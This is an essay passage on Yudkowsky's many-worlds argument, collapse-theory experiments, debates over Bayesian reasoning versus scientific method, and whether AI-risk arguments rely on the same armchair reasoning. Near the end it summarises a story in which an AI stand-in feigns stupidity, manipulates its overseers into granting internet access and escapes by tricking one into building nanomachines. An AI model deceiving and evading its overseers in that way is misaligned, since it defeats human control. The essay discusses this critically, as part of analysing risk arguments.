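In the same survey, 58 per cent of respondents thought experiments would help decide between the viable approaches. Experiments can do so for objective collapse theories, which change the Schrödinger equation.

In 1986 GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed that every particle has a tiny chance of collapsing to a definite place without anyone measuring it. Their theory adds two constants, a rate and a length. The rate, λ, is about 10^−16 per second, so a single particle collapses roughly once in 300 million years. The length, *r*, is about 10^−7 metres, a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, and superpositions wider than this don't survive a collapse. A pointer contains about 10^23 particles, so about ten million of them collapse every second. Because the particles of a pointer in superposition share one wave function, the first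 collapse gives all of them definite places. The pointer therefore settles in one position in about a ten-millionth of a second.

A later version, continuous spontaneous localization, replaces the sudden collapses with a constant faint jostling. This version is much easier to test. Charged particles give off radiation when shaken, so if the theory is right, ordinary matter should emit faint X-rays that standard quantum mechanics does not predict.

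### X-rays under a mountain

*Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for this glow in a detector designed to find dark matter. The detector holds 5.9 tonnes of liquid xenon and is in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, beneath rock that blocks cosmic rays as well as about 3,600 metres of water would. The xenon is both the source of the X-rays and the material that detects them. The researchers used data from July to November 2021 and searched energies from 1 to 140 kiloelectronvolts.

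Xenon is a good choice because its nucleus has 54 protons. At energies of roughly 100 to 1,000 kiloelectronvolts, the protons in a nucleus radiate together and the electrons radiate separately, so the signal is approximately proportional to

(number of protons)² + number of electrons

For xenon this is 54² + 54, or 2,970, instead of the 108 expected if every particle radiated on its own. The formula is inaccurate at lower energies, which make up most of the range the researchers searched. There the electrons begin to radiate together too, and because their charge is opposite to that of the protons, the two kinds of radiation partly cancel. Aprile and colleagues were the first to include this effect in a search.

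They found no clear signal and set an upper limit on λ/*r*², the combination of constants that determines how bright the glow is. *Testing Spontaneous Collapse Models with Coulomb Mediated Squeezing* (2026) gives the limit as 0.003 per second per square metre. The originally proposed values give 10^−16 / 10^−14 = 0.01, about three times the limit. Aprile and colleagues describe this as the first experimental exclusion of values in the originally proposed ranges. The new limit is a hundred times tighter than the previous best, but the margin of exclusion is narrow because the proposed values were only order-of-magnitude estimates.

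Supporters of collapse have two ways out. They can choose a smaller λ. At a tenth of the original rate, the theory passes the test and a pointer still settles within a millionth of a second. They can also change the jostling itself. The result applies to "white" noise, which shakes particles equally at every frequency. If the noise is "coloured" and fades above some cutoff energy *C*, the expected radiation at energy *E* shrinks by a factor of

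*C*² / (*C*² + *E*²)

With a cutoff of 10 electronvolts, for example, X-rays of 1,000 electronvolts would be about ten thousand times fainter, and the xenon detector would miss them.

The same search tested the Diósi-Penrose theory, in which gravity causes collapse. The theory has one adjustable length, and a shorter length means more radiation. According to *Testing Spontaneous Collapse Models with Coulomb Mediated Squeezing*, the length must be at least about half a nanometre if the noise is white, but it can be as short as 10^−14 metres, some fifty thousand times less, if the noise is coloured. The length also has a maximum, because if it were too great, collapse would be slow enough for people to notice superpositions. Aprile and colleagues put the maximum at about 100 nanometres for an object a hundredth of a millimetre across, if collapse has to happen within a hundredth of a second,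 roughly the time resolution of the human eye. Experimenters have more or less ruled out the simplest version of the theory, which has no adjustable length. *Search for Spontaneous Radiation from Wavefunction Collapse in the Majorana Demonstrator* (2022), which used germanium detectors, strengthened the case against that version.

Suppose someone had split their probability for objective collapse equally between versions that the xenon experiment excludes and versions that predict no detectable X-rays. The result would then double their odds against objective collapse, which is one bit of evidence. The evidence would be stronger for someone who had put most of that probability on the simplest versions, as Yudkowsky's simplicity prior recommends, because coloured noise needs an extra constant to specify where it fades.

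None of this distinguishes many-worlds from Bohmian mechanics or from QBism. All of them expected the detector to find nothing.

### Heavier and heavier particles

Experimenters can also look for collapse more directly, by sending large objects along two paths at once and checking for interference. Researchers in Vienna did this in 1999 with molecules of 60 carbon atoms, which weigh about as much as 720 protons, and found the interference that quantum mechanics predicts. By 2019 they had found it with molecules of about 25,000 proton masses, and in 2025 they reported it with clusters of more than 7,000 sodium atoms, which weigh over 170,000 proton masses.

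These objects are still far too small to test the original collapse rate. In continuous spontaneous localization, the effect on an object smaller than *r* grows with the square of the number of particles. A cluster of 170,000 particles would therefore take about four days on average to lose its superposition, but it crosses the apparatus in a fraction of a second. A cluster would have to be roughly two thousand times heavier for collapse to be likely within a tenth of a second. However, interference experiments don't rely on the noise producing X-rays, so coloured noise weakens their limits on collapse theories less than it weakens the limits from X-ray experiments.

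### Could anyone test many-worlds itself?

Wallace mentions David Deutsch's proposal, made about 45 years ago, to simulate an observer inside a quantum computer. The observer starts with an atom that would certainly go right if sent through a sideways magnet. She measures whether it is up or down and records that she saw a definite result, but not which one. The experimenters then reverse the whole computation, including her memory of the result, and send the atom through the sideways magnet.

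If her observation collapsed the wave function, the atom will go right half the time. If there was no collapse, it will always go right. Each atom that goes right is therefore one bit of evidence against collapse. Nobody can run this experiment yet, though Wallace thinks progress in AI and quantum computing has made it sound less like science fiction.

A successful result would count against the view that observation causes a physical collapse, but Bohmian mechanics predicts the same result. A QBist outside the computer would also expect it, because she would treat the simulated observer as just another physical system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a person's experience within one branch should be no different from experience in a single world with collapse at every measurement, so introspection can't decide the matter either.

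People sometimes claim that an experiment favours one interpretation. When Google announced its Willow quantum chip in 2024, Hartmut Neven, the founder of its quantum AI laboratory, said the chip's speed lent credence to the idea that computation happens in many parallel universes. But the other interpretations also predict that the chip will work, so its success isn't evidence for one over another. In 2025, physicists who measured the speed of particles tunnelling through barriers argued that their results conflicted with Bohmian mechanics. A conflict would be surprising, because Bohmian mechanics is built to give the same statistics as standard quantum mechanics. If the data agree with the standard theory, the measured speed probably isn't the speed of a Bohmian particle.

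### What does "testable" mean?

In 2015, after Bensinger said that many-worlds was unusually difficult to test, a LessWrong user replied that it was untestable. Bensinger answered that testability is always relative to a rival. If no experiment can distinguish many-worlds from Bohmian mechanics, the lack of a test can't count against only one of them. Collapse theories make different predictions, so many-worlds can be tested against those, though he acknowledged that the technology to test the most popular ones didn't exist yet. The xenon result shows that this has begun to change.

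Another commenter thought this was a category error. In his view, an empirical claim is a claim that a certain experiment will have a certain result. He regarded quantum mechanics as a list of such claims and many-worlds as one of infinitely many possible stories about them. Experiments could contradict only the claims. He compared many-worlds to a Catholic's belief that evolution is how God unfolds creation, which doesn't become testable just because evolution is. He said that a prior that no data could ever change was only a mathematical way of writing down one's taste.

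Bensinger answered with Yudkowsky's spaceship, which nobody can observe once it is far enough away. If claims about it are only stories, he asked, how should its designers decide whether to keep life support running beyond that point? His opponent said they could keep a copy of the ship in Earth orbit and see how its parts wore out.

That is a sensible way to design a ship, but anyone who accepts it concedes that the designers can rightly use a law they tested nearby to reach a conclusion about a place they could never check. Such reasoning can't be merely a matter of taste. The commenter's objection works better against the choice between many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics, where the two sides accept the same equation and all the same predictions but disagree about what else exists.

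Much of the argument was about what "many-worlds" means. Bensinger included the claim that collapse never happens, which experiments can contradict. His opponent treated the absence of collapse as part of quantum mechanics and used "many-worlds" only for what one adds to it. Another participant similarly said that a collapse theory with its own predictions is a rival theory, not an interpretation, and all three were right about the claims they had in mind.

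Bensinger also said that the Sequences had used many-worlds precisely because it is so hard to test, as practice for decisions that can't wait for proof. The example suits that purpose only partly. Yudkowsky's best arguments are against physical collapse, which experimenters are already testing piece by piece. If they keep finding no sign of collapse, he will have been right early, which is what he wanted the example to show, but they could still find it. Experiments probably can't test the further claim that the other branches exist, rather than Bohmian particles or a QBist's expectations, so nobody is likely to find out whether he judged that claim well.

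## Does Bayesian reasoning conflict with scientific method?

Yudkowsky titled the essay about his choice of example "The Dilemma: Science or Bayes?" Pigliucci (2010), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Bayes and science*, answered that nobody has to choose between the two. Many philosophers of science think Bayes' theorem is a good model of how scientists already work, starting with some opinion of a hypothesis and adjusting it as results come in. Pigliucci had used Bayesian statistics in his own research and was sympathetic to this view.

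He had read three of the essays, two of them fictional, and offered his most charitable reconstruction of the argument:

1. The order in which scientists arrive at their theories matters.
2. Many-worlds is the better theory on non-empirical grounds, such as simplicity or beauty.
3. Preferring it on those grounds agrees with Bayes' theorem.
4. Most scientists insist on choosing between theories empirically.
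5. Most scientists therefore follow a path that Bayesianism opposes.
6. The non-empirical path is superior, and scientists should change their practice.

Pigliucci accepted the first step for the short term but thought the order shouldn't matter in the long run. He doubted that anyone could establish the second, and said that even a convincing case for simplicity wouldn't settle the matter. He called the fourth trivially true.

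He thought the argument broke down at the third step. Bayes' theorem is a rule for responding to evidence, and data that two theories predict equally well can't change the odds between them. The fifth step then fails too. He rejected the sixth because he regards science as a search for evidence that confirms or disconfirms theories, and because the simpler theory has often been wrong. A well-known example is the theory Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed in 1974, which elegantly united three of the forces of nature and implied that protons occasionally decay. In the 1980s, physicists monitored thousands of tonnes of water for such decays and found that protons last too long for the simplest version of the theory to be right.

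### Where do the odds start?

Ian Pollock, a commenter on Pigliucci's blog, agreed that the data can't distinguish between the two interpretations, but argued that the odds then stay at their priors, which need not be equal. He compared the theory of evolution with the theory that humans evolved and God then gave them undetectable souls. No experiment can distinguish between these theories, but the second is less probable because it makes an additional claim.

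Pigliucci had written that simplicity should not alter the priors. He called Pollock's reply a "good point" and said he had been talking about the odds after the evidence is in. But he still objected that if the argument was only about which theory to prefer before the evidence is in, Yudkowsky didn't need to bring in Bayes and still had to show that his theory was simpler.

The first objection is partly right. Probability theory guarantees that "evolution and souls" can't be more probable than "evolution", because the first claim includes the second. But the collapse theory doesn't include many-worlds. In both theories, the Schrödinger equation works for atoms. In many-worlds it also works for everything larger, while in the collapse theory it stops working somewhere. Each theory therefore makes a claim beyond the shared one, so the rule Pollock used can't rank them. Yudkowsky needs the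 simplicity prior for that, and Bayes' theorem doesn't supply it.

Another commenter favoured many-worlds but called arguments about priors the weakest kind of Bayesian argument. He wanted to see whether the conclusion held under a different prior. He was only slightly convinced, because he thought many-worlds was not much simpler than Copenhagen. In a reply under *The Dilemma* at Overcoming Bias, the writer, apparently Yudkowsky, also admitted that since nobody knows why the universe is simple in the first place, we have "no idea what Solomonoff prior we should be using".

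Pigliucci also stood by his point that some simple theories turned out to be wrong. A late commenter compared this to citing smokers who live to old age. The claim is only that simpler theories are right more often, which a few failures don't refute. That logic is correct, but researchers have counted how many smokers die early, and nobody has made a comparable count of simple theories, which would have to include the forgotten ones.

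### Do scientists follow the rule?

Yudkowsky's dilemma depends on a rule that a new theory must make a new prediction before scientists may prefer it to an old one. Several commenters at Overcoming Bias did not recognise this rule. One described science as a trade-off between explaining the data and keeping the theory compact. Without the need for compactness, he said, an astrologer could explain the motion of the planets and violence in the Middle East by adding enough special clauses.

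Another commenter thought that Copernicus's system of 1543, which at first fit the observations no better than Ptolemy's, had won through simplicity. The history only partly supports this, because few astronomers in the next fifty years believed that the Earth really moved. Most converts came after Johannes Kepler had worked out more accurate orbits and Galileo had observed Venus through a telescope. But Kepler and Galileo themselves had believed it earlier, on much weaker evidence, so the episode also fits Yudkowsky's account quite well.

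A commenter on Pigliucci's blog found a better counterexample. By 1904 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had a theory in which light travels through an invisible medium, the ether. In this theory, moving rods shrink and moving clocks slow down so that nobody can detect their own motion through the ether. Einstein's special relativity of 1905 made the same predictions without the ether. Lorentz's theory came first, but most leading theorists adopted Einstein's within about ten years, before general relativity gave them another reason to. Under Yudkowsky's rule, they should have rejected Einstein's theory until an experiment favored it over Lorentz's.

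This resembles many-worlds, where the newer theory also leaves something out and predicts the same results. The difference is that Einstein's theory gave physicists a working account of every measurement they made, while supporters of many-worlds are still arguing about what its probabilities mean.

Yudkowsky had an answer to examples of this kind. When a commenter claimed that most leading cosmologists accepted many-worlds, he replied that scientists don't always follow the scientific method. Physicists who embrace many-worlds are "acting rationally", he wrote, and those who reject it are "acting scientifically". By this standard, the physicists who preferred Einstein to Lorentz were also being rational rather than scientific. No example of scientists weighing simplicity could then count against him, but his complaint would apply only to an official set of rules for science, and the source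 of those rules is unclear.

Peter Turney, who has a doctorate in the philosophy of science, told Yudkowsky in a comment on *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science* that the "Science" in these essays was essentially Karl Popper's. Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it, and Turney pointed out that later philosophers had extensively criticised and revised this view. One difficulty is that an observation refutes a theory only if other assumptions are true. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, for example, Le Verrier could keep Newton's law by proposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it.

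Even Popper recommended simple theories, but his reason fits poorly with Yudkowsky's argument. He preferred them because they are easier to refute, and he thought this made them less probable.

### Evidence that doesn't come from experiments

Philosophers and physicists have had a similar argument about string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings. Nobody has tested it directly, but many physicists have worked on it for decades and trust it. Richard Dawid, a philosopher who trained as a physicist, defended their trust in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013). He gave three reasons why a theory might deserve trust before it passes a test: physicists have searched hard for alternatives and found none, the theory explains things that nobody designed it to explain, and earlier theories from the same research tradition have later passed their tests.

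To see how the first reason works, suppose physicists think it equally likely that their theory has no rivals or that nine undiscovered rivals fit the data just as well. If there are nine, their theory has a one in ten chance of being right, so their confidence in it is 55 per cent. They then search for rivals for years without success. If they had only a 20 per cent chance of missing all nine, the failure raises their confidence to 85 per cent. But if the problem is so hard that they had a 90 per cent chance of missing them all, their confidence rises only to 57 per cent. The argument therefore depends on how good physicists are at finding theories, which Dawid's third reason is supposed to help establish.

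George Ellis and Joe Silk attacked this approach in *Scientific Method* (Nature, 2014). They feared that physicists who relaxed the demand for tests would damage public trust in science. Their examples included string theory and Everett's many worlds. The physicist Carlo Rovelli argued more narrowly that scientists have always used such considerations to decide what to work on, but that they do not make a theory reliable. He also disliked the word "confirmation", which Bayesian philosophers use for anything that makes a theory more probable, but most people use for something close to proof.

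The existence of this dispute shows that physicists have no single official rule against judging theories before they are tested. But Dawid's arguments do little to support many-worlds. They rely on observations about how research has gone, which can have a likelihood ratio like any other evidence, whereas Yudkowsky relies on a prior. Physicists have also found alternatives to many-worlds, including Bohmian mechanics and QBism, so nobody can argue for it on the grounds that the search for alternatives has failed.

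### What can go wrong in private

Even if scientists have always weighed simplicity, they do it in public, where other people can find the mistakes. A cautionary example from quantum physics is John von Neumann's 1932 proof that no theory could explain quantum results by giving particles additional, hidden properties. The proof was valid, but von Neumann had unreasonably assumed that a rule about averages, which holds for quantum states, must also hold for the hidden properties, even for quantities that nobody can measure together. The philosopher Grete Hermann criticised this assumption in 1935, but hardly anyone noticed. In 1952 David Bohm published a theory of the kind that the proof seemed to forbid.

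The story supports both sides. Von Neumann was one of the best mathematicians of his century and still missed a gap in a short argument, so an amateur with a longer argument should worry about missing one too. But most of the profession also missed the gap, and Hermann, who was right about it, would have made a mistake by deferring to them. A critic and a counterexample, rather than an experiment, exposed the error.

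Small doubts also add up over a long argument. If the chances of error are independent, someone who is 95 per cent sure of each of six steps should be only about 74 per cent sure that all six are sound. If one step fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the argument no longer establishes it. Mark Friedenbach, a LessWrong contributor, had related doubts about relying on thought experiments.

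Scott Aaronson proposes that theorists constantly check their ideas against nature. Einstein could check general relativity against Mercury's orbit. Researchers working on many-worlds have no comparable check, because its closest rivals predict the same results.

Other people's opinions are a weaker check, but they are available. One reader at Overcoming Bias, Manon de Gaillande, told Yudkowsky "I don't believe you", arguing that most scientists wouldn't make such huge mistakes. Yudkowsky was pleased and took this as a sign that the reader had understood him. Another commenter objected that neither believing nor disbelieving the claim shows that someone has understood it. De Gaillande's reaction was good Bayesian reasoning, though incomplete. If Yudkowsky's argument were as clear as he said, more physicists would probably accept it, so their disagreement is evidence against it, but the strength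 of that evidence depends on how many of them have studied the argument.

Hanson's warning that both the most rational and the most irrational people tend to have lost trust in the sanity of others applies here too. Suppose one in five people who break with the experts in this way become better judges than the experts, and the other four become worse. If all of them feel they now see clearly, the feeling has a likelihood ratio of 1, and someone who has it should still put the odds of being in the better group at 1 to 4. They need other evidence, such as a record of predictions, to tell which group they are in.

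Turney advised readers to doubt everything, "but one at a time, not all at once". Another commenter recalled Hanson's similar advice to make radical choices on a few related points and conventional ones elsewhere. Yudkowsky did this with the physics by keeping the textbook equation and its predictions. But he also asked readers to accept an unfamiliar standard for choosing theories, so anyone who doubted many-worlds could suspect a mistake in either the physics or the standard.

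### Checking the model

Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, two statisticians who use Bayesian methods, make a more technical case for outside checks in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2013). They reject the common view that a Bayesian lists the possible models, gives each a prior and uses the evidence to find the most probable one. In their own work, every model on the list is usually false, so there is little use in asking which is probably true. They recommend fitting a model, simulating data from it and checking whether the simulated data look like the real data. If they don't, the statistician should change the model. Gelman and Shalizi consider this approach closer to Popper's than to the usual philosophy of Bayesianism.

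Updating is not enough when the reasoner has not considered the true hypothesis. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 90% of the time, but the reasoner has considered only that it is fair or two-headed. The reasoner tosses it 100 times and gets 90 heads. The first tail rules out the two-headed coin, so Bayes' theorem makes the reasoner certain that the coin is fair. Yet the chance of a fair coin landing heads 90 or more times in 100 tosses is less than 1 in 10^16. Simulating a fair coin would quickly reveal the problem, but comparing the odds of the two hypotheses never would.

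Reserving some probability for "something else" doesn't help much, because that hypothesis predicts nothing. The reasoner must notice the problem in some other way and then think of the bent coin. Yudkowsky knew that people have to do this. In his 2007 essay "Your Strength as a Rationalist", he described explaining away a stranger's odd medical story that turned out to be false, and told readers to treat their own confusion as a warning. This is an informal version of the check Gelman and Shalizi recommend.

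Their method doesn't count against many-worlds directly. Physicists have checked the predictions of quantum mechanics thoroughly, and the interpretations that share those predictions all pass. But nobody has checked the simplicity prior that is supposed to choose between them in this way. That would require a large collection of old disputes between theories, scored by a fixed measure of simplicity, to see how often and how strongly the prior would have favored the winning theory.

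### Hallquist and Alexander

On 30 July 2015 Topher Hallquist, a blogger who had contributed to LessWrong, published an article called "LessWrong against scientific rationality". His main charge was that in the Sequences "attacking mainstream scientific rationality was always the entire point", as quoted in r/SneerClub's *LessWrong against scientific rationality*, a discussion on a forum hostile to the site. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander quoted Hallquist at length and answered him point by point in Slate Star Codex's *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*.

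Hallquist accepted that many-worlds was a reasonable view and that a dedicated amateur could sometimes hold strong opinions where experts disagree. He objected that Yudkowsky had not sent readers to physicists who defended other interpretations. Alexander found a comment in which Yudkowsky did something close to this. It told readers to check a textbook or Richard Feynman's book *QED*, or to ask a physicist they trusted whether Yudkowsky had got anything wrong. Yudkowsky also said he relied on the fact that none of his readers, who included Aaronson, Hanson and thousands of others, had told him his physics was wrong. His reasoning therefore had some outside review, mostly from volunteers reading a blog.

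Hallquist also wrote that Yudkowsky was sure that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky had put the probability at 80 to 90 per cent, but only for the core technology working. He had declined to estimate whether humanity would survive long enough to use it, which he called the weakest link. Alexander used his own guesses for the missing estimates and got 90% × 75% × 10%, or about 7 per cent overall. He added that people who had signed up for cryonics thought a small chance was worth the price, and gave it 12 per cent on average in a LessWrong survey.

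Alexander largely agreed with Hallquist's general charge of overconfidence. He found Yudkowsky "overconfident as heck a lot of the time" and had told him so. Yudkowsky had referred him to an essay arguing that people should keep track of their uncertainty but needn't worry much about the social conventions for displaying it, but Alexander was not persuaded. This policy also has a practical problem, because readers can't check the calibration of someone who doesn't state his probabilities, and Yudkowsky never gave one for many-worlds.

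Hallquist mainly argued that people need the rules of science because they are not ideal reasoners. He was willing to suppose that an ideal reasoner would not need them, but he compared throwing them out for that reason to abolishing the police because Superman wouldn't need them. Most people depend on institutions for their safety and food, and he thought scientific institutions might be the only way for ordinary people to make progress on very hard questions. He also found it strange to complain that scientists take thirty years over a problem unless one has a faster method.

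Alexander replied that clear thinking, like rocket science, may be a learnable skill, and that universities hardly teach it. He called the Sequences "a cry for textbooks". He wanted cancer researchers who understood both cell biology and probability, and denied that anyone was proposing to replace the biology with probability.

His example from his own work is more persuasive. When patients asked him whether a drug was safe or whether therapy would work better, he would ask two of the leading psychiatrists in his state, who would confidently give him opposite answers. He couldn't follow the experts because they disagreed, and he couldn't tell the patients to wait fifty years for better studies, so he had to weigh the evidence himself.

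He also offered parapsychology as a better example than quantum mechanics of Bayes conflicting with Science. A well-conducted meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found evidence for psychic powers with a p-value below 1.2 × 10^−10. Chance alone would produce results that strong less than once in eight billion times, but flawed research is another possible explanation. Suppose someone gives psychic powers a prior probability of one in a million, and one in ten to the idea that small errors and selective publication could produce such results across a whole field. Both explanations predict the meta-analysis about equally well, so the odds remain 100,000 to 1 in favor of flawed research.

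The example shows why a prior is necessary. But most scientists don't believe in psychic powers either, and Alexander says that everybody already reasons this way in the right circumstances. A commenter under Pigliucci's post likewise argued that doctors who judge homeopathy only by its trials, without asking whether it could possibly work, rate it far too favorably. These cases fit Pigliucci's view that Bayesian reasoning is part of good science better than the choice between science and Bayes in Yudkowsky's title.

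Hallquist later replied to Alexander, in a passage quoted at r/SneerClub, that neoreactionaries, who want to return to monarchy and white supremacy, had gained a toehold on LessWrong even though one of their main writers made glaring factual errors. Alexander had already conceded that a community willing to consider ideas before there is proof will sometimes accept bad ones, though a stricter community will reject some good ones. They disagreed about which mistake was doing more harm.

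### Replace the institution, or believe the odds?

Much of this argument is about two different proposals. One is that scientists should stop requiring experiments and replication and instead accept whichever theory a Bayesian calculation favours. The other is that an individual should believe what the evidence makes probable, even if scientists have not yet accepted it.

Yudkowsky's explicit statements mostly support the second proposal. He defended the demand for experiments as a safeguard against human bias, and did not want even a Nobel laureate to feel free to forget about them. His ambitions for the profession appear in his story "The Failures of Eld Science", where a master of the future scolds the scientists of the past for thinking it acceptable to take thirty years over a problem, but the remedy in the story is better training. Hallquist's comparison with abolishing the police is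 therefore unfair if aimed at the first proposal, which Yudkowsky did not make, although a title that offers a choice between science and Bayes is easy to misread that way.

Pigliucci's objection about evidence also fails against the second proposal, because an individual can have unequal priors, and data that fit both theories leave those priors unequal.

Hallquist's point about human limits still applies in a different form, because people can only follow their own estimates of the true probabilities, and those estimates may contain a hidden premise or omit the right theory. Hanson's point also still applies, because people who are wrong to trust their estimates can feel just as sure as those who are right. Both objections are reasons to be less confident than the calculation suggests, especially when no result will ever correct it, though they don't mean that one should always defer to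 scientists.

A commenter at Overcoming Bias wondered why the second proposal mattered. If Bayes beats science only where theories have no testable consequences, he wrote, "that's a pretty weak reason to care". Alexander's patients are one answer, because people often have to act before the studies are done, and their estimates then have consequences. But nobody has to act on an interpretation of quantum mechanics by a certain date, so physicists can leave that question open.

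The second proposal also conflicts with science much less than the essay's title suggests. A physicist can privately give many-worlds a probability of 80 per cent and still think textbooks should not present it as established fact, because readers may have different priors and no experiment can settle the matter for them. Yudkowsky went further when he wrote that there was no rational controversy left to teach, which is a claim about what the whole profession should accept. That claim is closer to the first proposal, and his own account of why scientists demand experiments is a good argument against that proposal.

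## Does the case for AI risk depend on the same way of reasoning?

A patient who needs treatment today has to choose before the good studies are finished. Yudkowsky thought that people would face the same problem on a much larger scale with AI, and this is where critics connect his physics to his warnings. Their method argument says that he reached both conclusions in an armchair, ahead of any experiment, so anyone who distrusts this way of reasoning about quantum mechanics should distrust it about AI too. (The track-record argument is separate, because it concerns how good his judgement is rather than how he reasons.)

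### Choosing before the test

Yudkowsky made part of the connection himself. In *When Science Can't Help*, another essay from May 2008, he answers a reader who wondered why he cared about untestable questions. He says scientists are unlikely to get easily tested questions wrong. He worries about questions that will one day have large and definite consequences but that nobody can easily test now.

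Yudkowsky's main example is cryonics. About 150,000 people die every day, and anyone who wants to be frozen has to arrange it before knowing whether future technology could revive them. Some people say they will believe in cryonics when somebody has been revived. He repeats a friend's comparison of this to refusing to get into an ambulance until it has reached the hospital.

He also argues that the lack of a successful revival is very weak evidence against cryonics. Suppose a new cancer drug would have had a 90 per cent chance of producing a good trial by now if it worked, and no chance if it didn't. Without such a trial, the odds that the drug works fall to a tenth of what they were. Now suppose that, even if revival will be possible one day, there was only a 1 per cent chance of anyone managing it with present technology. The lack of a revival then multiplies the odds that it will be possible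 by 0.99, which leaves them almost unchanged.

They may still be low, though. The essay doesn't give the arguments for cryonics, so it only removes an objection. Similarly, nobody in 2008 had seen a superintelligent AI harm anyone, but nobody had built one, so the lack of harm was not evidence that such a system would be safe or dangerous. The probability of danger had to be estimated on other grounds.

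At the end of the essay, Yudkowsky jokes in brackets that an experiment sometimes refutes your theory by wiping out your entire species, and then you can try another hypothesis. He doesn't mention AI there, but the joke explains why he wanted people to reason about it ahead of the evidence. Scientists can usually correct their mistakes because they survive them. That is a good reason to think early about anything that could cause human extinction, but it applies equally to likely and unlikely dangers.

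### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, published the same month, makes a different connection, about how much a superintelligent AI could work out for itself.

In the story, people have an average IQ of 140 by our standards. One night the stars begin to flicker, one star per second, and over about seven weeks they transmit 4,194,304 bits. The best scientists on Earth work out that the bits form a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. Another picture arrives every ten years, and people use the differences between the pictures to deduce the physical laws of the place they show.

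Much later they realise that they are living in a computer simulation run by aliens who are slow and not very bright. The people pretend to be stupid, talk the aliens into giving them internet access, and trick one alien into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. The escape takes half a billion years for the people and three days for the aliens. The aliens are meant to stand for humans, and the people for an AI.

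Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein wasted almost all of his data. In its best-known line, he writes that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still favor Newton's theory. He adds that it might guess general relativity from the first frame if it could see a bent blade of grass.

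This matters for AI risk because experiments take time. Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, of which people spend 20 thinking and 80 waiting for results. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait 80 weeks for results. If it also needs only a tenth of the experiments, it finishes in about eight weeks. If an AI could replace most experiments with thought, people would have much less time to notice a dangerous project and stop it.

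titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, wrote a long rebuttal of the line about the apple in April 2023. The argument in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* is that the frames don't contain the necessary information, so no amount of intelligence could extract it.

A bit in a picture is a bit of evidence only if it is more probable under one theory than under another. A frame of 640 by 480 pixels may therefore provide little evidence, even though it holds about 7.4 million bits before compression and Yudkowsky calculated that Einstein needed only 27. titotal compares this to taking a photograph in a dark room with the lens cap on, where a better camera hardly helps.

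Three frames of a falling apple contain very little that distinguishes one theory of gravity from another. At 30 frames per second, an apple dropped from rest has fallen about 5 millimetres by the second frame and 22 millimetres by the third. Those three positions are enough to calculate one acceleration, but showing that it is constant would take a fourth. LessWrong's rerun of *That Alien Message* quotes a summary that makes a more modest claim, that people could deduce something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames. Even that isn't possible from the apple's position alone, since two positions give a speed but no acceleration.

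In Newton's theory, all masses also attract each other, but this attraction is too weak to show up on the webcam video. titotal imagines two apples of 100 grams, half a metre apart. Their attraction would move each of them by about a nanometre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze would push them several billion times harder. (titotal's figure for the movement is about ten times too small, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) On video, both apples fall straight down, with no visible movement towards each other. Someone who had never heard of the Earth would take that as evidence against mutual attraction. When Henry Cavendish measured the force between objects in a laboratory in 1798, he needed heavy lead balls and a delicate balance shielded from draughts.

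Other explanations fit the video at least as well. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be in a spaceship that is speeding up. The spaceship explanation is close to Einstein's starting point, that people in a closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration, so a superintelligence might well take a first step towards general relativity from the apple. But Newton's and Einstein's predictions for this fall differ by less than the width of an atom, and the frames give it no reason to prefer Einstein's theory.

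A commenter replied that the frames, for the same reason, don't favor Newton's theory over Einstein's. Newton's looks simpler to us, but general relativity might be about as simple for a mind that had spent lifetimes studying the geometry of curved spaces. titotal answered that a programmer simulating a falling apple would use neither theory and would just write in a constant downward force. The commenter thought titotal was confusing a law that takes little computation with one that is short to state.

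The many-worlds debate had also ended in disagreement about what a simplicity prior should count. Another commenter argued that the known laws of physics would fit in less than a kilobyte of code, so a few images hold more than enough data to identify them. Someone else pointed out that the program would also have to describe the camera, the planet and the apples, which takes far more code than the laws do. A reasoner that penalises longer programs might therefore prefer stranger laws that produce the picture more directly.

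titotal is right about the apple, but also attacks a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. titotal took him to mean that the superintelligence would consider general relativity fairly likely, whereas he said only that it would be considering the theory. On the weakest reading, his claim is almost empty. An ideal reasoner with a simplicity prior gives general relativity some probability before it has seen any apples at all.

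The commenter who defended general relativity's simplicity said he wasn't defending the claim about three frames, and that nothing he cared about depended on it. The case for AI risk mostly doesn't depend on it either. An AI trained on human writing would know about Mercury's orbit, the 1919 eclipse and everything else in the physics journals. titotal agrees that no real AI would be as limited as the one with the webcam.

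Critics sometimes say that Yudkowsky's case requires an AI that doesn't need experiments. One anonymous commenter on r/SneerClub called this a key part of Yudkowsky's argument that an AI could become superpowerful very quickly. A biologist there doubted that anyone could get far in biology by calculating from physics, because each level adds complications. The story is less extreme than this criticism suggests, since its people read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from those experiments than the aliens had. But they do design working machines for an alien world with hardly any trial and error. titotal's argument counts against forecasts in which an AI designs such machines in our world within days, with as little trial and error. It counts much less against forecasts in which the AI takes years and runs its own experiments.

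### Asteroids and thought experiments

Mark Friedenbach's criticism went further than titotal's. He ran a LessWrong reading group on *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* until May 2015, when he gave it up and announced his departure from the site in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*. While looking for opposing views to give the group, he had listened to talks by people who think about future technology. He concluded that the philosophers among them made the worst mistakes, usually by arguing from analogies instead of building models and testing them.

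Friedenbach's example was a common claim that people could no more predict a superintelligent AI than a chimpanzee could predict a person. He answered that people can reason about things they have no intuition for, as string theorists do with eleven dimensions. He thought that the Sequences recommended experiments in general but left them out of the essays on quantum physics and AI, which gave readers "definitive conclusions drawn from thought experiments only".

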